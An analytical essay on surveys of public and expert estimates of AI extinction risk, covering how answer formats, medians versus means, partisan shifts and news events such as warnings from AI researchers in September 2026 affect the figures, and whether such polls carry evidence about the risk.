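The public's most common answer for the probability of extinction from AI is 1 percent, the median is 15 percent and the mean is 26 percent. These differ because the answers are skewed, with many close to zero and a long tail of high ones. Since the median is 15 percent, the lower half of answers averages at most 15 percent, so the upper half must average at least 37 percent to bring the overall mean to 26 percent. If the lower half averages 5 percent, the upper half must average 47 percent.

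Experts' answers are skewed too. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Comparing the public's mean with the researchers' median makes the public's estimate look five times as high. The ratio is three when comparing medians and 1.6 when comparing means.

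Both the median and the mean are defensible summaries. If people voted between the median and any other figure, each choosing the one closer to their own answer, the median would win. The mean is the probability that results from agreeing to adopt the view of a randomly chosen member of the public before knowing who it is. The mode is harder to defend because Rethink Priorities estimated the share of zeros with a separate model, so a peak at "approximately 1%" doesn't necessarily mean that more people typed 1 than 0. Forecasters sometimes combine probabilities with a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of high outliers, but here it would be zero because some of the answers are zero.

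The choice between the mode, median and mean can change a policy decision. In a toy case where a government should forbid a new AI system if extinction is more than 2 percent likely, it would allow the system if it used the mode but forbid it if it used the median or the mean. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution, and warns that people who answer in percentages may not fully understand what their numbers imply.

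A comparison with its previous poll suggests that people connect words and numbers loosely. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities offered 2,444 adults words instead of percentages, and estimated that 46 percent of the public would call extinction from AI within 50 years "not at all likely". If they correspond to the 46 percent who gave the lowest probabilities in June, "not at all likely" covers probabilities up to almost 15 percent. The June question allowed an extra 27 years, which would account for part of that range. Even so, few forecasters would describe a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as "not at all likely".

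### Other polls that asked for percentages

Few researchers have asked the public for numerical probabilities. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a 2018 survey of 395 Americans, and *Beliefs about the end of humanity* covers five studies in the United States and China. Both papers deal with extinction from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament and asked about extinction both from any cause and from AI.

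Polls since then have been small or informal. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024) reports what its two researchers call a "casual little survey" of around 570 Americans. Kestin and Soares surveyed people at Nate Soares's talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of such risks, asked 500 American and Dutch residents for a percentage before showing them news items about AI. The table gives the results in percentages and excludes any effect of the talk, arguments or news.

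| Survey | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 15% | 26% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% | – |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Extinction from AI within a century | – | 13.5% |
| AI Impacts | Extinction or substantial disempowerment, if very advanced AI is developed | 11% | 24% |
| Kestin and Soares | Extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |
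| *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* | Extinction from any cause within 100 years | 5% | 16% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% | – |
| *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (US) | Extinction from any cause this century | 5% | – |

The Harvard audience's figures are the easiest to explain because they come from 89 people who chose to attend a talk on how AI will kill everyone.

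The three medians for extinction from any cause agree closely, though this may be partly because 5 is a popular round number. They are hard to reconcile with Rethink Priorities' median for extinction from AI alone, which is three times as high. Every extinction caused by AI is also an extinction from some cause, so a single group of people could not consistently give both answers. The samples and dates differ, and Rethink Priorities did its survey just after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, which the questionnaire quoted. If respondents read the statement before giving their probability, as the order of the published results suggests, they had just seen AI mentioned alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Naming a cause can also raise the answers, as it seems to have done in YouGov's verbal poll.

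The Existential Risk Observatory now has little faith in such numbers. Its preferred question doesn't mention AI and asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. When it also asked for the probability of extinction from AI, many people who saw no existential risk from AI still gave one, sometimes a high one. Some of them had apparently never considered the possibility.

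Good numeric data from outside the United States are even harder to find. The Dutch respondents took part in a small experiment on communication, and the 5 percent median from *Beliefs about the end of humanity* covers only Americans. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities (2024) surveyed 1,452 adults in Great Britain, but in its key question it asked them to list likely causes of extinction, not to give probabilities.

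### One in 50, or one in 30 million

The figures in the table are percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute also tried another answer format with respondents from its sample of graduates, and the results were very different.

In the first survey, the graduates' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 percent, between the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the experts' 3 percent. In a follow-up, the institute showed respondents ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

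Two percent is 1 in 50, so the gap for AI is

$$\frac{1/50}{1/30{,}000{,}000} = \frac{30{,}000{,}000}{50} = 600{,}000$$

or nearly six orders of magnitude. For extinction from any cause, the factor is 750,000. By the first method, the median graduate thought extinction from AI five times as likely as the median superforecaster did. By the second, the graduate thought it about a hundred thousand times less likely than the superforecaster had.

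Several things changed at once. The unit went from percentages to odds, and larger numbers now meant smaller risks. Respondents saw examples, some of them extremely rare. They were also answering for a second time, after a chance to think about the subject. The method as a whole can move the median by a factor of 600,000, but the result doesn't show which part of it did so.

The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes when the graduates answered in percentages, and half when they answered in odds. Their view of how AI compares with other dangers seems to have changed little, even though the change of format eliminated any agreement on the size of the danger. These are ratios of medians, so individual respondents may have been less consistent.

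The date by which the graduates expected extinction fits their percentages better than their odds. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, reports that the median graduate expected humans to go extinct in 2500. If the risk is the same every year and the chance of extinction reaches 50 percent by 2500, the chance by 2100 is about 11 percent, roughly twice the 5 percent that the median graduate gave. At the yearly risk implied by odds of 1 in 15 million by 2100, reaching 50 percent would take about 800 million years. Anyone who believed both the odds and the date would have to expect nearly all the risk to come after 2100.

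But the date may be no more reliable than the odds. The median graduate also expected only 9 billion more people to be born, whereas at the current rate of roughly 130 million births a year, about 62 billion would be born by 2500. The institute didn't collect people's reasons, so it's hard to tell what they had in mind, and some may have just named a year that sounded far away.

### Medians can jump even when the question stays the same

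Using the median may partly explain the size of the gap. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes several 2017 studies in which Spencer Greenberg asked Americans online about extinction within 50 years. Two samples of more than 200 people each were asked an identically worded question, and their medians were 1 percent and 0.00001 percent, which differ by a factor of 100,000.

The median can change a lot when a few people change their answers, if one large group gives negligible probabilities, another gives 1 percent or more, and few answers fall in between. Suppose 49 percent of people answer 1 in 10 million and 51 percent answer at least 1 percent. The median is then at least 1 percent, but it falls to 1 in 10 million if two people in every hundred move from the higher group to the lower one. Statisticians usually recommend the median because a few extreme answers can't distort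 it, but that doesn't prevent this kind of shift.

The means in Greenberg's studies stayed between 11 and 18 percent, so a tiny median is compatible with a large mean. That may also be true of the institute's follow-up. If one respondent in ten had answered "1 in 2", the mean would have been at least 5 percent. Only the median is known to have dropped from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, and people who gave high probabilities may not have changed their minds.

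### Why the format matters so much

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards numbers they have just seen, even irrelevant ones. A graduate who has just read the chances of a lightning strike and of a newborn becoming president might therefore give a much smaller probability than one who has seen no examples. If anchoring is the cause, listing more common events, such as rolling a six, should raise the answers, even if people still answer as "1 in X". Showing the rare examples as percentages should also lower answers given as percentages.

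The examples could also work by informing people. Some may not know how small a one-in-a-million chance is until they see it next to familiar events. In that case the second set of answers would be better than the first, whereas anchoring would only replace one bias with another. Researchers could test this by varying arbitrary numbers that carry no information about rare risks, such as serial numbers. If anchoring is the cause, these numbers should still change the answers.

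Some evidence suggests that showing people small numbers lowers their answers even when the unit stays the same. AI Impacts collected answers with a text box, a slider or buttons showing ranges, and people who used the buttons gave substantially lower probabilities. Nathan Young, who worked on the survey, suggested that buttons for "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more socially acceptable. Greenberg's respondents also chose from a list, and six of its eighteen options were below 1 percent. His lower median equals 1 in 10 million, about as low as the institute's odds, but his other median was higher, so a list with small options doesn't reliably produce such a low figure.

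A percentage scale may also inflate small probabilities because people prefer whole numbers. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, respondents typed a percentage for extinction within 100 years. Twenty percent typed 0 and 12 percent typed 1, but only 4 percent typed anything in between. Rounding alone can't explain the institute's result, because 1 in 30 million rounds to 0 percent, not 2. The preference for whole numbers could explain it only if people treat 1 or 2 percent as the smallest answer short of "impossible". In that case, people should still give high percentages when shown examples of rare events, and they should give lower probabilities when asked for odds, even without examples.

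Some polls use answer scales that cannot record very low probabilities. A 2013 survey by Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley of 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries offered 1 in 100 as the lowest option, labeled "No chance, almost no chance". Kestin and Soares used "under 5%" as their lowest range and counted it as 2.5 percent when calculating averages. If every respondent thought the probability was one in a million, the average would still be 2.5 percent.

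The same data support a broader explanation, that many people think extinction is possible but very unlikely, have no specific probability in mind, and answer on whatever scale they are given. On a percentage scale, "very unlikely" becomes 1 or 2 percent. After a list that includes 1 in 10 million, it might become a smaller probability. This would explain why people can be sure of answers that change so easily. In the 2018 survey, the median respondent rated their confidence in their 100-year estimate at 65 out of 100, and the most common rating was 100, yet 49 of the 395 respondents volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. They may have been confident that extinction was unlikely without being confident in the figure they gave.

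The attitude can't be completely fixed, since the same respondents' median rose from 1 percent for 50 years to 5 percent for 100 years and 20 percent for 500. The best test would use events with known frequencies. If people put their lifetime chance of dying from lightning at 1 percent, their 1 percent for AI deserves little trust. If they give a roughly correct percentage for lightning but say 2 percent for AI, the 2 percent is more likely to reflect a real belief.

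One possible explanation for high answers is that some people say "50 percent" when they mean that they don't know, as Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999). If so, 50 should be far more common than 45 or 55, and less common when people can choose "don't know". Some researchers try to prevent this confusion by defining 50 percent for respondents, as in the questionnaire in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), where it means an event is "equally likely as unlikely".

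If a tenth of Rethink Priorities' respondents had said 50 percent only because they didn't know, leaving them out would lower the mean from 26 to about 23 percent. Leaving out a fifth would lower it to 20. The effect is worth correcting, but most of the mean would remain. These answers also can't explain the change in the graduates' median, because 50 percent is far above the median in either format.

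Finally, some respondents may have misunderstood the odds. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may take 1 in 700 to be a greater risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the larger number. A worried graduate who made this mistake would enter a very large X. If many did so, the people who gave the highest percentages in the first survey would tend to give the largest values of X in the second. The institute could check this if it can link the two sets of answers.

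### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could separate the effect of the unit from that of the examples by randomly assigning people to four groups and asking each person only once. The table shows what would happen if only one cause were responsible.

| Answer format | If rare examples are the cause | If the unit is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage, no examples | High | High |
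| Percentage, rare examples | Low | High |
| 1 in X, no examples | High | Low |
| 1 in X, rare examples | Low | Low |

If answers were low only in the last group, that would suggest it takes both changes together to lower them. If answers were high in all four groups, the institute's result would probably have more to do with asking the same people twice, or with an unstable median. The researchers should also publish the means and full distributions, since the median alone could again jump between two clusters of answers.

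Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on extinction from AI, although it would be cheap. At the rate Rethink Priorities paid in 2023, an experiment with 600 people in each group would cost about $1,800 in rewards.

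## Do the answers hold steady over time, after news and after argument?

A government that bases a bound on a poll may keep using that bound for years, so it matters whether people would give the same answers later. Few surveys can show this because, as Our World in Data points out, most AI surveys capture only a single moment. The most useful series on extinction comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race.

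The share of YouGov respondents who were very or somewhat concerned was 46 percent in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 43 percent that November. It had fallen to 36 percent by December 2024, according to *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, Nanji's summary of YouGov's results. The share was 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent that June (YouGov, 2025), and 45 percent around 1 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

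A change between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll, because both contain sampling error. If the polls find shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the margin on the change is

$$1.96\,\sqrt{d\left(\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}\right)}$$

where *d* allows for weighting. The spread of YouGov's weights in 2026 implies a *d* of about 1.65. The table applies that value to every survey and assumes that the one in March 2025 had about 1,100 respondents, like its neighbours.

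| Survey | Sample | Concerned | Change in points | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | – | – |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | −3 | ±2.9 |
| December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | −7 | ±4.6 |
| March 2025 | about 1,100 | 37% | +1 | ±5.2 |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | +6 | ±5.2 |
| April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | +2 | ±5.3 |

Only the fall during 2024 is well outside its margin of error. The changes of 3 and 6 points are so close to their margins that rounding could determine whether they exceed them. Over longer periods, the 9-point rise from December 2024 to April 2026 is clearly too large to be sampling error, but the first and last readings differ by one point. The margins are only a rough guide because these are opt-in samples.

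Changes in method probably don't explain the dip. The 2023 surveys covered all adults, while those of June 2025 and April 2026 covered only citizens. Non-citizens are less than a tenth of adults, so even if they were 20 points more concerned than citizens, leaving them out would lower the total by less than 2 points. The series excludes YouGov's second survey of April 2023, which added a screening question but got the same total. The order of questions did change, because the extinction question came last of three in April 2023, according to YouGov, but followed a long list of questions about deepfakes, surveillance, weapons and other harms in 2026. That might have raised concern in 2026, but YouGov had asked many of the same questions in March 2025, when only 37 percent were concerned.

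The dip may reflect Americans' general mood about AI. The share who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent in March 2025 and 47 percent that June, and was 46 percent in April 2026. Concern about extinction rose over the same period, so answers to the extinction question may partly express a dislike of AI. However, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025, so people weren't becoming more pessimistic about everything. Some general measures also moved less. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52 percent of adults more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, against 50 percent a year earlier.

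### The same total from different people

The 46 percent of Americans who were concerned in 2023 may not be the same people as the 45 percent who were concerned in 2026. If a million Americans become concerned and another million stop, the total stays the same.

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse, drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews, and their answers in 1956 predicted those in 1960 about as well as they predicted those in 1958. If people had gradually changed their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well. Converse inferred that a minority had a fixed opinion and that everyone else answered as if at random. He later called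 such answers non-attitudes.

In the simplest version of this model, a share *s* of people always give the same answer, and the rest draw a new answer each time from the same overall distribution. The total then stays constant, apart from sampling error. If *V* is the variance of the answers, the correlation between people's answers in two interviews is

$$r = \frac{s\,V + (1-s)\times 0}{V} = s$$

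because the people who draw new answers contribute nothing to the covariance. Suppose 45 percent are concerned and *s* is 60 percent. About 20 percent of people would then give a different answer at the second interview, and no ordinary poll would detect it.

Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that vague questions could also produce low correlations. Somebody with a steady but middling view might choose "somewhat concerned" one day and "not very concerned" another. If this explanation applies to AI, averaging a person's answers over several surveys would reveal a real opinion. But if Converse is right, the average for many people would show only which answers they tend to pick when they have no opinion.

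Nobody appears to have published a study that asked the same people twice, months apart, about extinction from AI. The closest is a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which interviewed 1,241 Americans in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. It asked what impact AI would have on the United States over the next 10 years. The share expecting a negative impact fell only from 42 to about 40 percent, and the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64. In the simple model, this correlation would mean that about two thirds had a fixed view.

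People's opinions about AI's impact were fairly stable between interviews. Their correlation of 0.64 was close to the 0.66 for how often people said they had used AI in the past month. But the 0.64 leaves out about 150 people, apparently because they gave no opinion in at least one interview. Views on extinction are probably less stable, because fewer people have settled on one. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 18 percent weren't sure how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, compared with 8 percent who weren't sure about its effects on society. The "not sure" share for extinction was 13 percent in April 2023, so three years of news about AI did not make people more certain.

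### How deep the concern goes

People have little reason to form a settled view on something they rarely think about, and only 6 percent of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues.

In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 63 percent of Americans were very concerned about deepfakes and 45 percent about AI replacing jobs, but only 18 percent about AI ending humanity. Of the fifteen harms YouGov listed, the fewest people were very concerned about the reinforcement of social biases, but even that figure was 37 percent. It's understandable that deepfakes trouble more people, since they are already common, but anyone who thought extinction a serious prospect would presumably worry about it at least as much as about biased software.

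The share who are very concerned about extinction has barely moved. It was 19 percent in April 2023, 18 percent that November, 16 percent in June 2025 and 18 percent in April 2026. This could be a committed group of about one American in six, which would be a firmer basis for a claim about public opinion than the 45 percent total. It could also be that different people hold this view at different times.

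AI may not stay a low priority for the public. Jain compares it with abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened. A visible AI disaster might change people's answers just as quickly, and a bound based on today's polls would then be out of date when a government most needed it.

### Party feeling

John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people have many conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer survey questions according to the ones that come to mind, so their answers are partly stable and partly random. Suppose a woman has ten thoughts about AI, four of them alarming, and answers based on whichever one she happens to recall. She has a 40 percent chance of saying that she is concerned. If she then reads three frightening articles and each adds one alarming thought, seven of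 her thirteen thoughts are alarming and the chance rises to 54 percent, even though she has never estimated the risk.

Zaller also explained that people who follow the news tend to accept messages from their own political side and reject those from the other. Attentive people on both sides therefore move together when political leaders agree and move apart when leaders disagree.

Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned. In September 2026, YouGov found that 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were. Even if each survey had included just 300 liberals, the margin of error on the change among them would be about 10 points, so their 19-point rise is very unlikely to be chance.

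The split may be recent. In April 2026, 52 percent of Democrats, 48 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of independents were concerned, and the gap between the parties was well within the margin of error. Party and ideology don't match exactly, so some of the difference from September may come from how YouGov grouped people. Other evidence is mixed. When YouGov asked earlier in 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, by 46 to 37 percent. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decisions, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, but its measure combined extinction with many other worries.

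The pattern fits Zaller's theory, but it doesn't prove that politicians caused it. Liberals may distrust AI more because a Republican president has been in office since January 2025, or because they dislike the owners of the AI companies. If cues from politicians are responsible, the gap should be widest among people who follow politics closely, which YouGov could check.

The divergence is a problem for using the answers to set a bound, because liberals and conservatives face the same probability of extinction. Suppose both groups had given an average estimate of 20 percent in 2023, and liberals now gave 30 percent while conservatives still gave 20. A rule that set the upper bound at the higher group's average would raise the bound by ten points. If liberals were 30 percent of the public and everyone else still averaged 20 percent, a rule that used the overall average would raise it by three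 points.

A government could count only the shift in opinion that both sides share, which has been close to zero since 2023. But people sometimes divide along party lines over real evidence, as Americans did over climate change, and ignoring one side's shift would then throw away good information. To know whether this is happening with AI, the government would need an independent reason to think that liberals are right, and it could then use that reason directly instead of the poll.

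### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, many people heard about the risk of extinction for the first time. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton and others had given similar figures before, but to a much smaller audience.

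This episode should show whether warnings can change the public's answers, and two YouGov reports suggest that they did. One, on a poll from 18 to 21 September, is headlined with the claim that concerns about AI "are rising quickly". YouGov found that 45 percent of independents called AI's risks very serious, closer to the Democrats' figure than to the Republicans'. The other report, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, describes rising worry in Britain in the week of the warnings.

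News coverage doesn't always have this effect. During Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the media were full of warnings about humanity's future. According to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, only 18 percent of Britons said that AI first made them think of risks to humanity's survival, while 50 percent thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. These figures were essentially the same as in an earlier survey. However, the question could miss a rise in concern, because someone can become more worried about extinction and still think of jobs first.

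The American question about the end of the human race would be a better test, but YouGov's headline figures for September cover only liberals and conservatives. If liberals are about 30 percent of adults and conservatives about 35 percent, the overall share who are concerned would range from 46 percent, with 35 percent of everyone else concerned, to 55 percent, with 60 percent concerned. The rise since April could therefore be from 1 to 10 points. It's also unclear whether YouGov interviewed these people before or after Coxon's post.

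Even an exact figure would not isolate the effect of the warnings. The change between two polls has several parts:

$$\text{change} = \text{effect of the warnings} + \text{change that would have happened anyway} + \text{sampling error}$$

Concern about extinction may have risen substantially even without the warnings. From December 2024 to April 2026, it rose by a little over half a percentage point a month, and at that pace it would have reached about 48 percent by mid-September. Quinnipiac University Poll also reported in March that Americans' views of AI were becoming more negative, and Gallup found that they had worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement. Annenberg found no such trend in the expected impact of AI between winter and summer, although opposition to new local data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent. It's therefore hard to say what would have happened without the warnings.

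Researchers could use people who hadn't heard the warnings as a control group and subtract their change in opinion from everyone else's. But after 110 million views and weeks of coverage, these were probably people who pay little attention to news, and their opinions may change differently anyway. Researchers could instead ask about nuclear war and pandemics in the same surveys. If concern about these rose as well, general anxiety would be a more likely explanation than anything Coxon or Hubinger wrote. They could also show the warnings to a random half of a sample that hadn't seen them. That would measure the effect of reading the posts, but not of discussing them with friends for a month.

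The effect may also fade. YouGov's reading of 46 percent in April 2023 came soon after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the figure was ten points lower by the end of 2024. There is no reading from before the letter, so the letter may not have caused the peak. Even so, a government that had based a bound on public concern in spring 2023 would have found less concern 20 months later.

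### After an hour of argument

The Harvard study by Kestin and Soares followed individuals, but only for one evening. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI might cause extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

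The median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which the study reports as a rise from 50 to 70 percent. This overstates the effect, because people chose from seven ranges and a few answers crossing a boundary could move the median by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Sixty-one percent of people did not change their answer, while 29 people raised it and six lowered it.

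Those who knew least about the subject moved most. The table omits one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is good evidence that some people's estimates can change within an hour, but we can infer little from it about how far the general public would move, because the audience had chosen to attend. No control group answered twice without hearing the talk, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. The study had no follow-up, so the new answers may not have lasted.

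Estimates did not vary significantly with familiarity before the event, but afterwards people with less familiarity gave higher ones. Newcomers had the most to learn, so it would be reasonable for them to move most. But if they were catching up with better-informed people, the two groups' estimates should have differed at first and then converged. Perhaps newcomers hadn't yet met the strongest objections, and would lower their estimates once they did. The more familiar people may also have been too attached to their old views to respond to good arguments. The study included only ten self-described experts, too few to settle this.

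### Learning or having no opinion?

People who already have an opinion may change their answers because they learned something new. Someone who assumed that AI companies considered their products safe had a good reason to raise their estimate after reading Hubinger's post. Stable answers are also hard to interpret. About the same share of Americans were concerned in April 2023 and April 2026, although AI advanced enormously in between. Good and bad news may have cancelled out, or the public may have paid little attention to either.

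Bayes' rule gives a sharper test. People who learn from evidence can't expect their own probability to rise or fall. If they expected next month's news to raise it from 15 to 20 percent on average, they should already be at 20 percent. In symbols, if *p<sub>t</sub>* is someone's probability at time *t*,

$$E[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{what they know at } t\,] = p_t$$

Estimates that predictably jump after each round of warnings and then drift back would violate this rule. Concern can follow the same cycle without violating it, because people can stop worrying about a danger while still thinking it just as likely.

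Learning also limits how much people's estimates should bounce around. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) that for someone who follows Bayes' rule, the squared changes in their probability must on average satisfy

$$E\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] \le p_0(1-p_0)$$

where *p*₀ is the starting probability. For a person who starts at 15 percent, the limit is 0.1275. Each move of 10 points uses up 0.01, so such a person should make no more than about 13 moves of that size on average, over any number of years. If people's estimates rose and fell by 10 points every month, they would pass the limit in little more than a year, and most of that movement could not be learning.

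The change over one evening at Harvard is too small to fail this test, since a newcomer's move from 50 to 70 percent counts as only 0.04 against a limit of 0.25. Applying the test to the public would require numerical estimates from the same people over several years, and the existing polls recorded answers in words from different people. A pollster could start by asking a panel for percentages every few months, including periods with little news about AI. If their estimates kept rising after warnings and falling back in the quiet months, a bound based on the latest poll would mainly reflect how recently the public had heard a warning.

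## Do lay estimates carry evidence about how large the risk is?

A poll is evidence about the size of a risk only if people would probably have answered differently had the risk been different. If a smoke alarm rings as often without a fire as with one, its ringing isn't evidence of a fire. Americans might likewise express much the same concern about AI to pollsters whether it was about to kill everyone or was harmless.

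Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let *H* be the hypothesis that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In terms of odds, the rule is

$$\frac{p(H \mid \text{poll})}{p(\text{not } H \mid \text{poll})} = \frac{p(H)}{p(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{p(\text{poll} \mid H)}{p(\text{poll} \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the poll result if *H* is true divided by its probability if *H* is false. Suppose a government gives *H* a probability of 3 percent, or odds of 3 to 97, and the likelihood ratio is 1.2. The odds become 3.6 to 97, and the probability rises to about 3.6 percent. If the ratio is 1, the probability stays at 3 percent.

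| Likelihood ratio | Probability after the poll, starting from 3% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 1.2 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 5.8% |
| 5.7 | 15% |
| 11.4 | 26% |

The last two rows correspond to the public's median and mean in Rethink Priorities' survey. A government that raised its estimate from 3 percent to the public's median would be treating the survey result as nearly six times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't.

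Nobody can measure this ratio directly, so a government has to consider how a real danger would affect people's answers. People might notice something alarming when they use AI, read about accidents, or hear warnings from experts. If people only repeat what experts say, a poll adds nothing for a government that has already heard them. An official who read the Anthropic employees' warnings in September 2026 may have had good reason to raise their estimate of the risk. Raising it again because voters had read the same warnings would count the evidence twice.

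### Why crowds can be accurate

A crowd can be right even when its members know little. The French mathematician Condorcet proved the classic result in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of people vote on a yes-or-no question, each has a probability *p* of being right, and their votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

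Adding voters makes a majority more likely to be right only if the typical voter is right more than half the time. If each person is right 55 percent of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 people is right 99.9 percent of the time. If each person is right only 45 percent of the time, a majority of 1,001 is almost always wrong.

The case for trusting a crowd's numerical estimates depends on individual errors cancelling out. The standard example is a contest at an English livestock fair, which Francis Galton described in *Vox Populi* (1907). Almost 800 people guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the median guess was within 1 percent of the true weight.

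Suppose people's estimates are too high by *b* on average, individual errors around that average have a standard deviation of *σ*, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *ρ*. The expected squared error of the crowd's average is then

$$b^2 + \rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

Only the last term shrinks as the crowd grows. If the crowd has 2,407 people, the size of Rethink Priorities' sample, and *σ* is 25 percentage points, then with no bias and no correlation the average is typically off by half a point. With a correlation of 0.1, it is typically off by about 8 points, which makes it about as accurate as the average of ten independent people. Any shared bias adds to this error.

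### Why extinction is a hard case for crowds

Visitors to Galton's fair could see the ox whose weight they were guessing, and the butchers and farmers among them had learned from earlier animals whether they tended to guess high or low. Nobody gets such feedback about extinction, so there is no reason to assume that the typical respondent does better than chance on a question such as whether the risk is above 2 percent.

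People's errors are unlikely to be independent either, since many people follow the same news and have seen the same films about killer robots. Even mild influence can make a crowd's answers less informative. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) let students revise their answers to factual questions after seeing other people's. The answers moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group. Answers about AI range from 0 to 100 percent, but that spread doesn't rule out a shared bias.

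People share a well-documented bias in estimating how often causes of death occur. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that respondents overestimated rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimated common ones, such as stroke. If this bias carries over to AI and the true risk is small, the public's average estimate will be too high. The finding is less helpful if the risk is large, so a government can't use it to decide how much to correct the figures without already knowing the size of the risk.

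The graduates gave very different answers in percentages and in odds, which suggests that the answer format is another source of shared error. Everyone who fills in the same questionnaire uses the same format, so it biases their answers in the same direction.

Errors also can't cancel near the end of a scale. If the best estimate is 1 percent, an answer can be at most 1 percentage point too low but up to 99 points too high. This pulls the mean up, so the median is usually safer. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares the median and mean of the public's answers to questions from *ForecastBench*, an ongoing test of forecasts about events that haven't happened yet. The median had a Brier score of 0.145 and the mean 0.159. Lower is better, since the score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome.

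### Aliens, asteroids and acts of God

People's answers about other hazards are one check on their competence. In YouGov's survey of April 2023, 25 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and the same share thought it at least somewhat likely. Sixty-two percent thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Eighteen percent of Americans, and 30 percent of adults under 30, thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within ten years.

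The ten-year answers are the hardest to defend. *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) argues that humanity would probably not have survived for 200,000 years if natural hazards were very dangerous. It concludes that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year, or 1 in 1,400 per decade. People who expect extinction within ten years must therefore be thinking mainly of human-made dangers or divine intervention, and few specialists would call extinction from nuclear war likely so soon.

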